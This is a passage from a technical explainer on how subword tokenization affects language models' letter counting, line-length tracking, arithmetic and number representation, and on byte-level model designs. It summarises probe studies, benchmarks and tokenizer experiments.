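
A probe can also predict a count without detecting any letters. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, found that word length alone predicted the right count 43.9% of the time in their first test, compared with 31.1% for always choosing the most common answer. Length helps because a word must be fairly long to contain the same letter three times. The researchers therefore compared their probes with predictors that received only simple facts about the word, such as its length and which letters it contains. The probe did better than these predictors in only 2 of 16 models.

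Matching word lengths left other clues to the answer. About half the questions with the answer 3 were about the letter e, so the letter in the question was one clue. The number of repeated letters in the word was another, since a word with none can only give a count of 1. Acharya and colleagues then rebuilt the test to make these clues useless, and the probe beat the simple predictors in 14 of 16 models, by up to 26 points. The models therefore contain information about letter counts, but less than the first scores suggested.

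Datta and colleagues trained a separate probe for each letter, so the first of these clues couldn't help their probes, but word length could. On the rebuilt tests, Acharya and colleagues' probes were only about 10 to 15 points more accurate than the models' own answers. Even this gap doesn't prove that models fail to use what they have computed, because the probes were trained on hundreds of examples and the models were given only three.

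Models can also miscount repeated whole tokens, a task that doesn't require recovering letters. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) reports a mismatch between the model's representations and its answers in this task too.

### Counting characters along a line

Some models keep track of characters well in a different task, predicting where a line ends. Emails, code and scanned documents often have a maximum line width, so a model trained on them has to estimate how many characters are already on the line, even though it receives only token numbers. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026, first published in October 2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues investigated how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model from Anthropic, does this.

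Researchers tested a language model on a range of prose after removing the line breaks and inserting new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model usually predicted the breaks correctly at every width. In one example, the lines have at most 50 characters and the current one has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters with its space and full stop, so the model predicts a line break. The shorter word "tin" would have fit.

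The model's embeddings encode each token's length. In the first two layers, several attention heads use this to estimate the number of characters since the last line break. Each head roughly multiplies the number of tokens by the average token length, about four characters, and corrects for tokens that are longer or shorter than usual. Each head's estimate is imprecise, but the sum of their outputs is more accurate.

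The model represents each count as a point on a curve that winds through about six dimensions, rather than as one number that grows along the line. This keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable without making the vectors for large counts extremely long.

Other attention heads compare this count with the length of earlier lines. Each responds most strongly at a certain distance from the end of the line, and together they indicate how many characters are left. Near the end of the network, the model combines this number with the length of the likely next word. If the word is too long to fit, the model predicts a line break.

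Gurnee and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the dimensions that contain the count. The model's predictions became much worse at line breaks but hardly changed elsewhere. In the "aluminum" example, they also replaced the part of the vector that represented 42 characters with its average value for other counts. The model then changed its prediction as if the line were shorter or longer.

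The researchers also found text that disrupts the count. Programmers use "@@" in lists of code changes, where it can mark a new starting point for counting. When the researchers inserted it into the "aluminum" example without changing the line's length, some of the counting heads attended to it as well as to the last line break, and the model no longer predicted the new line correctly. They tried 180 pairs of characters in the same places. Most had a moderate effect, and many of the most disruptive pairs were also common in code.

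A subword model can therefore learn to add up a property of its tokens that the input doesn't show, but this doesn't mean it can count r's. Probes for the number of characters were typically off by about five, which is too large an error for counting letters in a word. Line breaks are common in training text, and each one gives the model practice in estimating length, but text rarely gives it similar practice in counting a particular letter. This difference could explain much of why the model is good at estimating length and bad at counting letters.

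### Spelling the word out first

Newer models often avoid the problem by spelling out the word before they count. This makes the letters separate tokens, much like Zhang and colleagues' quotation marks, and numbering the letters keeps a running count in the text. Many models spell better than they count, so this replaces a hard task with several easier ones.

A model can still miscount a word's letters after spelling it out. *From Outcome to Representation* (2026) gives an example in which a model counts the letters in "strawberry". The model first misspells the word as "s, t, r, a, w, b, r, e, r" and counts nine letters. It then spells the word correctly but miscounts the ten letters as nine. It gets ten only when it writes a number after each letter.

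Hou and colleagues tested how well reasoning helps in more practical tasks. SubTokenTest contains 1,700 problems in which models have to, for example, read maps made of characters or line up the columns of a table. The table gives results for some of the tasks, in per cent. DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, and o4-mini can reason with a low or high budget:

| Task | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | o4-mini, low | o4-mini, high | GPT-5 |
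|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct text from keystrokes | 0 | 94 | 95 | 98 | 100 |
| Read a map from the game Sokoban | 79 | 99 | 74 | 89 | 98 |
| Find five in a row diagonally on a board | 30 | 81 | 42 | 97 | 94 |
| Find differences between two character patterns (F1) | 7 | 97 | 58 | 95 | 98 |
| Encode or decode a cipher | 30 | 43 | 14 | 38 | 40 |
| Align a table's columns | 41 | 24 | 34 | 59 | 36 |

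The two settings of o4-mini give the cleanest comparison, because the model and its tokenizer stay the same. More reasoning improved its results on all six tasks and more than doubled them on the diagonals. Hou and colleagues attribute such gains to models breaking tokens into characters as they reason. They tried to keep the tasks logically simple, but comparing two grids requires a lot of bookkeeping, and longer reasoning helps with that too. The gains therefore don't measure how much of the difficulty came from tokenization.

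Reasoning doesn't eliminate errors on these tasks. GPT-5 got only 40% of the ciphers exactly right, although its answers were on average 96% similar to the correct text. DeepSeek-R1 aligned fewer tables than DeepSeek-V3. GPT-5, the newest model in the study, came out in August 2025, so later models may well do better.

The extra reasoning also takes many more tokens. DeepSeek-R1 used about 2,100 tokens per problem to reconstruct text from keystrokes, while DeepSeek-V3 used only 21. On one board, DeepSeek-R1 used more than 12,000 tokens repeatedly reconsidering how to break up a single row.

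Smaller models benefit less from reasoning. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output solved none of the keystroke problems and did worse than an ordinary model of the same size on most tasks. Hou and colleagues forced it to reason for a set number of tokens while it converted biological sequences, such as DNA, by fixed rules. Its results improved up to about 2,000 tokens and then got worse.

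The original strawberry question is no longer a good test. In November 2025, Rabe and colleagues found that leading models answered it correctly but could still get variants wrong, such as "strawberry" misspelled with an extra r, or a made-up word. They chose these examples from a few attempts to make the models fail, so the examples don't show how often such errors occur. They also report signs that developers had trained recent models on the question itself, so a correct answer may come from memory rather than counting.

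## Numbers and arithmetic

Subword tokens hide the digits of a number just as they hide the letters of a word. Arithmetic also depends on place value. In 8302080, the first 8 stands for eight million and the second for eighty. A model therefore has to learn which digits each token contains and which places they occupy, and the places a token covers depend on where the tokenizer splits the number.

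Ordinary BPE splits numbers by frequency, like any other text. GPT-3's tokenizer had tokens for some three-digit strings but not for others, with no clear pattern, so it split four-digit numbers in several ways. Many newer tokenizers follow a fixed rule instead. Some give each digit its own token. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI created a token for every string of one to three digits, and the tokenizer splits longer numbers into groups of three, starting from the left.

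### Grouping from the left and from the right

People also write long numbers in groups of three, but they start from the right, as in 8,302,080. The difference matters in an example from Singh and Strouse, 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536:

| Grouping | First number | Second number | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the left | 830, 208, 0 | 352, 945, 6 | 118, 315, 36 |
| From the right | 8, 302, 080 | 3, 529, 456 | 11, 831, 536 |

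With grouping from the right, each token of the answer is the sum of the two tokens in the same position: 8 + 3 = 11, 302 + 529 = 831 and 080 + 456 = 536. If a sum goes over 999, the model carries a 1 to the next token on the left.

With grouping from the left, the same additions give 830 + 352 = 1182, 208 + 945 = 1153 and 0 + 6 = 6. After the carry, these become 1183, 153 and 6. The digits are right, but the answer is one digit longer than the numbers being added, so the tokenizer would split it into 118, 315 and 36. The first token is in units of ten thousand in the two numbers and a hundred thousand in the answer. None of the answer's tokens is the sum of two input tokens, even after the carry.

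Singh and Strouse tested this on the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They could only send these models text, not tokens, so they used commas to make the tokenizer group digits from the right. The test had 90 addition problems with seven- to nine-digit numbers, each preceded by eight solved examples. Adding commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%. These models are out of date, but the experiment shows how much the grouping alone can matter.

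To test whether commas helped only because people usually write long numbers that way, Singh and Strouse replaced them with spaces, full stops, dollar signs or hash signs, as in 8#302#080, and found little difference. They also tested whether the extra tokens themselves helped. Separators that kept the grouping from the left, as in 830,208,0, added just as many tokens to the prompt but didn't improve the results and often made them worse. The model sometimes added zeros to the end of a number, perhaps because 830,208,0 looks like an unfinished 830,208,000. Extra spaces around the plus and equals signs didn't help either, although they lengthened the prompt from 195 tokens to 240, almost as many as with commas (247).

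### Errors in the fourth digit

Singh and Strouse then gave GPT-3.5 a larger set of 1,300 additions and controlled the length of the answers. With grouping from the right, it got only 25 wrong. With grouping from the left, the result depended on whether the answer was longer than both numbers:

| Length of the answer (grouping from the left) | Problems | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the longer number | 900 | 93.8% |
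| One digit more than the longer number | 400 | 8.25% |

When the answer was longer, nearly all the errors had the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. The wrong digit was off by one slightly more often than by other amounts, but otherwise it varied a good deal.

The worked example suggests a possible reason. The fourth digit of its answer is the 3 in 1183, which no longer fits into the first token. A model that adds tokens in matching positions would have to keep this digit and put it at the start of the next token. This is a guess, since Singh and Strouse didn't look inside the model. They do take such a regular error as a sign that the model follows some systematic procedure.

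They attribute the errors to misalignment between the numbers and the answer, but the model handled some misalignment well. In 600 of the 900 problems in the upper row, the two numbers had different lengths, so only the longer one lined up with the answer. Even if all 56 errors in that row came from these problems, the model solved more than 90% of them. It seems to fail only when neither number lines up with the answer.

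The difficulty of the additions doesn't explain the errors either. A longer answer always involves a carry into a new digit, but the model solved nearly all of the same problems when the digits were grouped from the right. Its accuracy also didn't clearly rise or fall with the number of carries. Most of the remaining errors, in both groupings, were off by one in the last digit of a token, which is where a carry from the next token would arrive. Singh and Strouse suggest that three-digit tokens might help with long numbers because a carry crosses a token boundary only at every third digit.

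The model could also regroup the digits itself. When the solved examples repeated each problem with commas before answering, it did nearly as well as when it was given the commas. Writing only the answer with commas helped much less. As with spelling out a word before counting its letters, the model could use the numbers with commas once they were in the text, but it did not convert them internally.

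Commas raised accuracy by 14.5 points in GPT-4, compared with 22.2 in GPT-3.5. The effect shrank further in the June 2023 version of GPT-4 but grew again in GPT-4 Turbo. Singh and Strouse conclude that larger models are better at overcoming the tokenizer's grouping. But they had to guess that GPT-4 is larger than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo, and the models may also differ in their training.

### How models group digits now

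When Singh and Strouse wrote their paper in early 2024, most of the leading models gave each digit its own token. Practice has since become more mixed. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, inspected the vocabularies of common open models, and Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, classified eight leading models from 2025:

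| Tokens for numbers | Models |
|---|---|
| One digit each | Llama 2, Mistral, Gemma 1 to 3, Qwen up to 2.5, Gemini 2.5 |
| Several digits | Llama 3, Llama 4, OLMo 2, Phi-4, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek v3.1, Kimi K2, GPT-OSS, GPT-5 |

Meta switched from single-digit tokens to longer ones with Llama 3, but the more recent Solar Open uses single-digit tokens. Kreitner and colleagues count Qwen 3 among the models with longer tokens. Earlier Qwen models used single-digit tokens, so either the developers changed the rule or the classification is wrong. Neither list shows whether digits are grouped from the left or from the right.

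Researchers rarely account for these differences. Baeumel and colleagues examined 120 conference papers from 2024 and 2025 on numerical reasoning in language models. Only 11 mentioned how the models split numbers, while 83 compared models of both kinds without mentioning it. The tokenizer could therefore explain part of the differences these papers report between models, but it is hard to know how much.

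### Remainders on a circle

To add two numbers, a model needs an internal representation of them. Researchers have found that models encode the remainders of numbers, especially after division by 2, 5 and 10. The remainder of n after division by 10, written n mod 10, is the last digit of n.

A vector can represent a remainder as a position on a circle. For division by 10, each step of 1 is a turn of 36 degrees, so 7, 17 and 27 all end up at the same point. To add two numbers, one adds their angles. The number 7 is at 252 degrees and 5 is at 180. Together they make 432 degrees, or 72 after a full turn, which is the position of 2, the last digit of 12. For a remainder after division by T, the two coordinates of n are

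(cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T)).

They repeat every T numbers, so researchers call them periodic features.

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for such features in the embeddings of the numbers from 0 to 999. They put the embeddings in numerical order and used a Fourier transform, which measures how strongly the values repeat at each period. They found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, and also in GloVe's word vectors. The peaks even appeared in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because people write round numbers more often. A repeating pattern alone is therefore no evidence that a model can tell remainders apart.

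Fu and colleagues therefore also trained linear probes to predict n mod T from the embedding of n. They adjusted the scores for guessing,

score = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T),

so 0 means no better than chance and 1 (or 100%) means perfect. For T = 10, an accuracy of 55% gives a score of 50%. A transformer with about 300 million parameters scored 96% for T = 2 and 85% for T = 10. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a stronger peak at period 10 after training on the same text, but its probes did no better than chance.

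A simplified version of their proof shows how this can happen. Suppose the embedding of n is a single number, the last digit plus B times the number formed by the other digits. If B is 0.001, then 7, 17 and 27 get the values 7.000, 7.001 and 7.002. Numbers with the same last digit stay close together, and a linear probe can easily separate them from the others. If B is 20, the values of 7, 17 and 27 are 7, 27 and 47, and those of 8, 18 and 28 are 8, 28 and 48. The last digits now cycle from 0 to 9 over and over along the line. A linear probe can cut the line into at most ten stretches, so it classifies at most 10.9% of the numbers from 0 to 999 correctly. The pattern with period 10 is equally strong in both cases, but when B is 20, numbers with the same last digit are too far apart for a linear probe to separate them from the others.

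### What text teaches about numbers

To find out how a model learns remainders from ordinary text, Fu and colleagues trained the transformer on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web pages with different kinds of information removed. All versions kept the peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, but the probes gave very different results:

| Change to training | Score for n mod 10 |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4% |
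| The model sees at most eight numbers together | 77.2% |
| The model sees at most 64 tokens together | 72.0% |
| The model sees only one number at a time | 45.0% |
| The model sees only two tokens together | 40.6% |
| Numbers replaced by sequences of numbers from other documents | 28.8% |
| Each number replaced by a random one with the usual frequencies | about 0% |

A model can therefore learn a good deal about numbers' last digits from the words around them, even if no two numbers appear together in its training data. It learns more when the data also shows how numbers occur together. How often each number appears is not enough on its own for the model to learn about last digits.

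Existing models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion, scored at least 98% when finding remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. For division by 7, only DeepSeek-V3 did well, with 84.4%, and most of the others were near chance. The first three remainders depend only on a number's last digit, while the remainder after division by 7 depends on all its digits.

The probes also did well on numbers up to 999,999, which most of these models read as two or three tokens. A probe scored 99.1% for n mod 10 using the vector at the last token, halfway through Llama 3 8B. Fu and colleagues consider these numbers a harder test because the last token doesn't determine the whole number, but it does contain the last digit, which is enough to find n mod 10. The probe did no better than chance for n mod 7, which also depends on the earlier tokens.

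Knowledge of remainders may help a model learn arithmetic. The ordinary version of the 300-million-parameter model learned six- and nine-digit addition faster than the version trained on random numbers. But a model trained on random numbers also misses everything else it could have learned about numbers from text, so the difference in speed could have other causes.

### When the tokenizer makes remainders necessary

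Fu and colleagues also trained models only on addition, and the tokenizer made a large difference. In one comparison using numbers of up to six digits, a model whose tokenizer split them into three-digit tokens developed the periodic features, and probes could read the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. The researchers found neither the features nor readable remainders in a model that received most of the numbers as single tokens.

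Three-digit tokens force the model to calculate remainders. If a pair of tokens is 702 and 529, the sum is 1,231, so the model has to write 231 and carry the 1. With a and b as the two tokens in a position, the answer token is

c = (a + b + carry) mod 1000.

The remainder after division by 1,000 also determines the remainders after division by 10, 5 and 2. These models used the same table of vectors for input and output, so learning to predict the right token also shaped the embeddings. If the whole sum is one token, it doesn't wrap around at 1,000. The model only has to connect two numbers with a third, which it can do in many ways.

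Differences in token frequency may confound this comparison. There are a million numbers with up to six digits but only a thousand three-digit groups. If most of the numbers have their own token, each token appears much more rarely, and that alone could prevent the model from learning the features.

A second experiment avoids this problem because it used only sums up to 999, with one token for each number. There are about 500,000 of these problems, and the models saw each one roughly a thousand times. The remainders still didn't become readable, and the patterns in the embeddings varied with the random starting values and the training method. One run learned to solve problems it hadn't seen. But when the numbers had up to nine digits, split into three-digit tokens, every run developed the features. The three-digit problems are also easier to memorise, so neither experiment is conclusive by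 itself. However, rarity can't explain both results.

Fu and colleagues also tested other number bases. A model that learned addition in base 15 developed features with periods of 3, 5 and 15 instead of 2, 5 and 10, so the periods seem to come from the way numbers are written. In base 16, no useful features appeared. They argue that this is because 16, unlike 10 and 15, isn't a product of two smaller numbers with no common factor, so the problem can't be split into smaller independent ones. This explanation is less convincing, because the last digit in base 16 still shows whether a number is even.

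These results apply to models that learn only addition. Llama 3 has a single token for each number from 0 to 999, and its embeddings still encode remainders very well. A model can learn these features from ordinary text even when the tokenizer doesn't make them necessary.

### Reading and writing whole numbers

All the models so far used the same tokenizer for the numbers they read and the numbers they wrote. Baeumel and colleagues varied the two separately in small transformers with 3.4 million parameters, which they trained to add numbers of up to three digits, with sums no higher than 999. Each model received the numbers either whole or as three separate digits, and wrote its answer in one of the same two forms.

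They expected the form of the answer to matter more, because a language model trains on one output token at a time. A model that writes 578 as a single token has to pick it from 1,000 possible answers in one step, while a model that writes separate digits picks one of ten three times. Random guessing succeeds once in 1,000 attempts either way, but training gives more detailed feedback on separate digits. If the model answers 579, digit-by-digit feedback shows that only the third digit was wrong, whereas single-token feedback shows only that the whole number was wrong.

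In the main experiment, the researchers reversed the digits, so that 347 + 231 = 578 became 743 + 132 = 875. The model then wrote the units first and never had to know about a later carry. They also trained models on the usual order. The table shows the average accuracy of the best saved versions of each model, which they selected for probing:

| Numbers the model reads | Answer it writes | Accuracy, units first | Accuracy, usual order |
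|---|---|---|---|
| Separate digits | Separate digits | 100% | 100% |
| Whole | Separate digits | 98.6% | 100% |
| Separate digits | Whole | 98.9% | 95.7% |
| Whole | Whole | 85.3% | 89.9% |

Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the form of the answer causes the differences in performance. The results for the usual order fit this, since both models that wrote separate digits were perfect. With the units first, however, every model that read or wrote separate digits reached almost 99%, and only the model that both read and wrote whole numbers did much worse. The bottom row also shows how uncertain the averages are. Its two results differ by 4.6 points, although the order of the digits should make no difference when each whole number is one arbitrary token.

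Their stronger evidence on performance comes from the training curves, which were similar for models that wrote their answers in the same form. But the curves in the main comparison come from runs with a learning rate of 0.0001, while the best versions of both mixed models used a rate ten times as high, so some of the similarity may depend on this setting.

Probes gave a clearer result. The researchers tested which digits of the answer they could read from the model's vector at the equals sign, just before it began to answer. In models that wrote separate digits, units first, only the units digit was readable, and accuracy on the other two stayed near chance. In models that wrote whole numbers, all three digits became readable by the last layer. This pattern was the same whichever form the input numbers took. The output format therefore determines how much of the answer the model works out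 before it starts writing.

A model that writes separate digits in the usual order also has to look ahead, because the hundreds digit can depend on whether the tens produce a carry. The probes found some of this information. In the model that read whole numbers and wrote separate digits, probe accuracy rose from 12% to 69% for the second digit of the answer and from 18% to 56% for the third. Guessing scores 10%. In the model that used separate digits throughout, accuracy rose only to 29% for the second digit and 13% for the third, although the model added perfectly. A model may need to compute only whether there is a carry, not the later digit itself.

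### Separate pathways for hundreds, tens and units

Large models that write a three-digit answer as one token also have to work out all three digits at once. To find out how, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, searched the feed-forward networks of Llama 3 and OLMo 2 for neurons that responded to the calculation in one digit position. For example, a neuron might have a similar activation whenever the units digits of the two numbers were 7 and 1, whatever the other digits were.

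They then copied the activations of these neurons from one problem to another. In their example, the model is solving 347 + 231, which equals 578. The researchers replace the activations of the neurons for the units with those from 261 + 512, which equals 773. If the neurons handle only the units, the answer should become 573, with the first two digits unchanged. The table shows how often the model's answer changed in exactly the expected way for addition:

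| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion parameters | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

The swaps usually affected the intended digit much more than the others, which suggests that the models calculate each digit largely separately, even though they read and write each number as one token. The separation isn't complete, because swapping the neurons for the units in the smaller Llama 3 raised the probability of an answer with only the units changed by 31 percentage points, but also raised the probability of an answer with both the tens and the units changed by 11 points. The groups of neurons were also large. Together, they included about 60% of the neurons in each layer of the smaller Llama 3.

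The main test used only problems without carries, in which the positions are independent and so easier for a model to treat separately. The researchers report that the same mechanisms also operate in additions with carries.

The evidence is less clear for models that read single digits. *Modular Arithmetic* reports separate pathways in Gemma 2, which gives each digit its own token, and concludes that these pathways don't depend on the tokenizer. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, which has the same first author, instead describes the earlier results as showing three pathways in models with longer number tokens and only one in models with single-digit tokens. The second description fits the idea that a model computes only what it needs for its next token.

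### Reasoning instead of better tokens

Newer models can also do a calculation step by step in their written reasoning. Kreitner and colleagues tested eight models from 2025 on numbers with up to 15 significant digits, including decimals and negative numbers. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers for three of them, with as little reasoning as each allowed and with the maximum. Addition includes subtraction:

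| Model | Addition, little or no reasoning | Addition, maximum | Multiplication, little or no reasoning | Multiplication, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.6 | 98.4 | 14.2 | 97.8 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 74.6 | 92.4 | 20.2 | 63.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2 | 91.0 | 20.6 | 42.2 |

Gemini is the only one of the three models that splits numbers into single digits. It did best on addition with little reasoning and worst on both tasks with maximum reasoning, so these results don't show a consistent advantage for either kind of tokenizer. The models also differ in many other ways. Kreitner and colleagues told the models not to use a calculator but couldn't check whether the closed models used one.

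Reasoning takes many tokens. DeepSeek v3.1 used about 6,900 tokens per multiplication on average at the maximum setting. Kreitner and colleagues argue that a better way to represent numbers could save most of these tokens.

### One token for any number

A vocabulary can't have an entry for every possible number. Some researchers instead use one special token for all numbers and add the value to its vector, so that the input still identifies the number. The main difficulty is choosing a form for the value that a network can calculate with.

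An early method, xVal, multiplies the special token's vector by the number itself. Large numbers would make the vector extremely long, and networks usually rescale vectors to a standard length, which would erase the value. xVal therefore scales all numbers into the range −5 to 5, where very different numbers can end up too close together to distinguish.

FoNE represents a number by its positions on many circles, much like the periodic features that models learn by themselves. This makes addition easy, because the network only has to add angles. Multiplication has no such shortcut, and Kreitner and colleagues argue that the network has to recover the digits from the angles, multiply them and turn the result back into angles. They tried encoding the logarithm of each number, which turns multiplication into addition because ln(xy) = ln x + ln y. This made addition hard, and their attempts to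 combine the two encodings failed.

Their own method, BitTokens, uses the 64 bits in which computers usually store decimal numbers. One bit gives the sign, 11 give a power of two, and 52 give the digits of a binary fraction. For example,

6.5 = 1.625 × 2² = (1 + 1/2 + 1/8) × 2²,

so the fraction bits are 101 followed by zeros. Each bit becomes one coordinate of the vector, with the value −1 or 1. The method also adds the bits of 1/n, which lets the model turn a division into a multiplication. To write a number, the model predicts all the bits of the answer at once.

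Kreitner and colleagues compared these methods with single-digit and three-digit tokens in small models similar to GPT-2. They trained the models from scratch on web text together with comparisons and basic arithmetic:

| Scheme | Tokens for 8302080 | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Single digits | 7 | Consistently better than three-digit tokens |
| Three-digit tokens | 3 | Worse than single digits |
| xVal | 1 | Poor on all tasks |
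| FoNE | 1 | Learned addition but struggled with multiplication and division |
| BitTokens | 1 | Nearly perfect on comparisons and basic arithmetic |

Of these studies, the one behind the single-digit result comes closest to an experiment that Singh and Strouse had called for, in which the same model trains on the same data with different ways of splitting numbers. They also pointed out that a fair comparison is difficult, because a model with three-digit tokens trains on more numbers if both models get the same number of tokens, while a model with single digits uses more computation if both get the same numbers. Single digits also give more detailed feedback during training, as in the experiments of Baeumel and colleagues, so their advantage could have several causes.

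The whole-number tokens that did poorly in the other studies were arbitrary index numbers, which contained no information about the digits. BitTokens also uses one token per number, but it succeeded with tokens that encode every bit of the number and training that gives feedback on each bit of the answer separately.

Feedback on bits has its own drawback, because the number of wrong bits doesn't always match the size of the error. If the right answer is 7 (0111 in binary), an answer of 8 (1000) has four wrong bits and an answer of 3 (0011) has only one, although 8 is much closer. Kreitner and colleagues found that the models handled this in practice.

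Writing a number in several tokens can still be an advantage. When the researchers trained separate models on harder tasks, such as finding the mean of a list, both ordinary tokenizers did better than the methods with one token per number. They suggest this is because the model can work on the answer again with each digit it writes, while a single token leaves it only one step. All the methods did poorly on powers and standard deviations.

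Kreitner and colleagues tested BitTokens only in small models, and a general language model would need more than accurate arithmetic. The method gives each value only one code, so the model could not distinguish 1.5 from 1.50, although the second may indicate a price or a more precise measurement. A program would also have to find the numbers in a text before encoding them and determine, for instance, whether a string of digits is a quantity or a telephone number.

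## Models that read bytes or characters

A model that reads bytes needs a vocabulary of only 256 entries. With vectors of 4,096 numbers, its embedding table would have about 1 million parameters, compared with 805 million in Solar Open. The model reads each letter of an English text separately, but it has to learn which letters form words.

A model that reads bytes or characters has to process about four times as many positions as one that reads subword tokens. Its feed-forward networks therefore do about four times as much computation on the same text. Attention compares each position with all earlier ones, so the number of comparisons grows about sixteenfold.

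UTF-8, the standard text encoding, usually represents a Chinese character as three bytes, which don't correspond to the parts of the character. In *Bolmo*, Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) object to the common description of byte-level models as "tokenizer-free", because UTF-8 is itself a tokenizer, designed mainly for the Latin script.

### Plain byte models

The simplest design feeds bytes to an ordinary transformer. *ByT5* (2021) describes an early example based on mT5, a subword model covering more than 100 languages. Its developers changed as little of mT5 as possible so that any difference in results would come mainly from the switch to bytes.

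The developers did change the balance between the encoder, which reads the input, and the decoder, which writes the output. The two are about equally large in mT5, but the byte version worked better with a larger encoder, both for classifying text and for writing it. Some byte sequences aren't valid UTF-8, so the developers removed any invalid bytes from the output, though they never saw the model produce one.

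In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) also kept the plain design but added two training aids. Their models had up to 3 billion parameters. For the first 30% of training, the model read the average of four byte embeddings at each position, much as in the packing test by Gigant and colleagues. Over the whole of training, it therefore read 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 = 1.9 times as much text in the same number of positions. The second aid was a table of extra vectors for short byte strings, which gave each position some information about the bytes just before it.

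### Grouping bytes into patches

Many newer designs reduce the cost by grouping bytes into patches inside the network. They work in four steps:

1. A small local encoder reads the bytes and produces a vector for each.
2. The model combines the vectors in each patch into one.
3. A large global model processes the patch vectors. Most of the computation happens here.
4. A small local decoder combines the result with the byte vectors and predicts the next byte.

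If patches average four bytes, the global model runs a quarter as often as it would on single bytes. The simplest rule ends a patch after a fixed number of bytes, but this splits words at arbitrary points. Splitting at spaces works for English but not for Chinese or Japanese, which don't put spaces between words.

Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Byte Latent Transformer*, group bytes by how predictable they are. A small separate language model estimates the probability p of each possible next byte, and the method calculates the entropy

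H = −Σ p log₂ p,

which is high when many bytes are plausible. If 16 bytes are equally likely, as might be roughly true at the start of a word, the entropy is 4 bits. After "strawberr", a y is almost certain. If it has a probability of 99% and one other byte has the remaining 1%, the entropy is only 0.08 bits. With a threshold of, say, 2 bits, a new patch would start in the first case but not in the second. Long predictable stretches therefore form long patches, and the global model runs more often where the text is harder to predict.

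A subword tokenizer also tends to keep predictable strings together, but its vocabulary is finite. The Byte Latent Transformer (BLT) has no list of patches, so a patch can be any string. Its developers trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on up to 4 trillion bytes. They report that BLT matched subword models and improved faster with size when inference compute was held fixed, because longer patches free up computation for a larger global model.

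### Learning where to group

In BLT, the small model that sets the boundaries doesn't learn from the large model's mistakes. H-Net, introduced in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025), trains the boundaries together with the rest of the network. Its encoder gives each byte a vector, and a boundary score compares the vectors of neighbouring bytes:

score = ½ × (1 − cosine similarity of the two vectors, after learned transformations).

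The score is 0 if the transformed vectors point in the same direction, 0.5 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they point in opposite directions. A new chunk starts where the score is high enough. The main network then processes one vector per chunk, and the decoder turns the results into predictions for single bytes.

Training adjusts each parameter based on how a tiny change in it would affect the loss. A boundary is either present or absent, so a tiny change in its score usually has no effect. H-Net therefore also uses the scores to smooth the chunk vectors, which makes an uncertain boundary matter less than a clear one. When it calculates adjustments, it treats the yes-or-no decision as if it varied smoothly with the score. Training can then move boundaries without labels showing the correct ones. The design can also be stacked, with a second stage that groups chunks into larger ones.

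### Prompts that end inside a token

Byte-level models can also avoid a failure that subword models have with unfinished words. Minixhofer and colleagues give an example in which a tokenizer splits " Hello World!" into " Hello", " World" and "!", but " Hello Wor!" into " Hello", " Wor" and "!". If a user types " Hello Wor" and asks the model to continue, the natural continuation is "ld". But in training, the token " Wor" was hardly ever followed by "ld", because the tokenizer always encodes " World" as a single token.

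Suppose the letters " Wor" occur 1,000 times in the training text: 600 times in " World", 390 times in " Work" and ten times in rare names. If " World" and " Work" have their own tokens, the token " Wor" appears only in the ten names, so a subword model learns what follows it from those ten cases. A byte-level model learns from all 1,000 cases that the next letter is usually l or k.

The same thing happens when a prompt ends with a space. Most tokenizers attach a space to the word after it, so a space on its own is a different token that usually appears in other contexts. The cause is the leak that Gigant and colleagues measured with end marks. In an unfinished prompt, the place where the last token ends gives the model wrong information about what comes next.

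### Tests of spelling and letter editing

The usual test of character skills is CUTE (Edman, Schmid and Fraser, 2024), which is designed to measure how well models have learned the spelling of their tokens. It has 14 kinds of question. A model might have to spell "there", add a b after every e (giving "thebreb"), or swap the t and r. Most letter tasks have a counterpart with whole words, such as adding "is" after every "the" in "the sky is blue". A model that can edit words but not letters can evidently interpret the instruction. In two further tasks, which Sims and colleagues illustrate, the model must pick whether "glad" or "apply" is closer to "happy" in meaning, and which is closer in spelling.

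Most of the models seemed to have learned the spelling of their tokens but couldn't use it well to edit text. *EXECUTE* (Edman, Schmid and Fraser, 2025) extended the test to eight languages, without the similarity questions. In English, Llama 3.3 spelled 99.5% of words correctly but inserted letters correctly in only 13.5% of cases.

Llama 3.3 averaged 96.4% in Amharic and 75.2% in English, although Amharic has far less text online than the other seven languages. Subword tokenizers have few tokens for the Amharic script, so they fall back to bytes and usually split each character into three tokens. The model also did very well in Tamazight and Santali, two other languages that have their own scripts and little text online.

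To find out why, Edman and colleagues tested English in two altered forms. One forced the model to read ordinary English letters as single-byte tokens, and the other replaced each letter with an Amharic character. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

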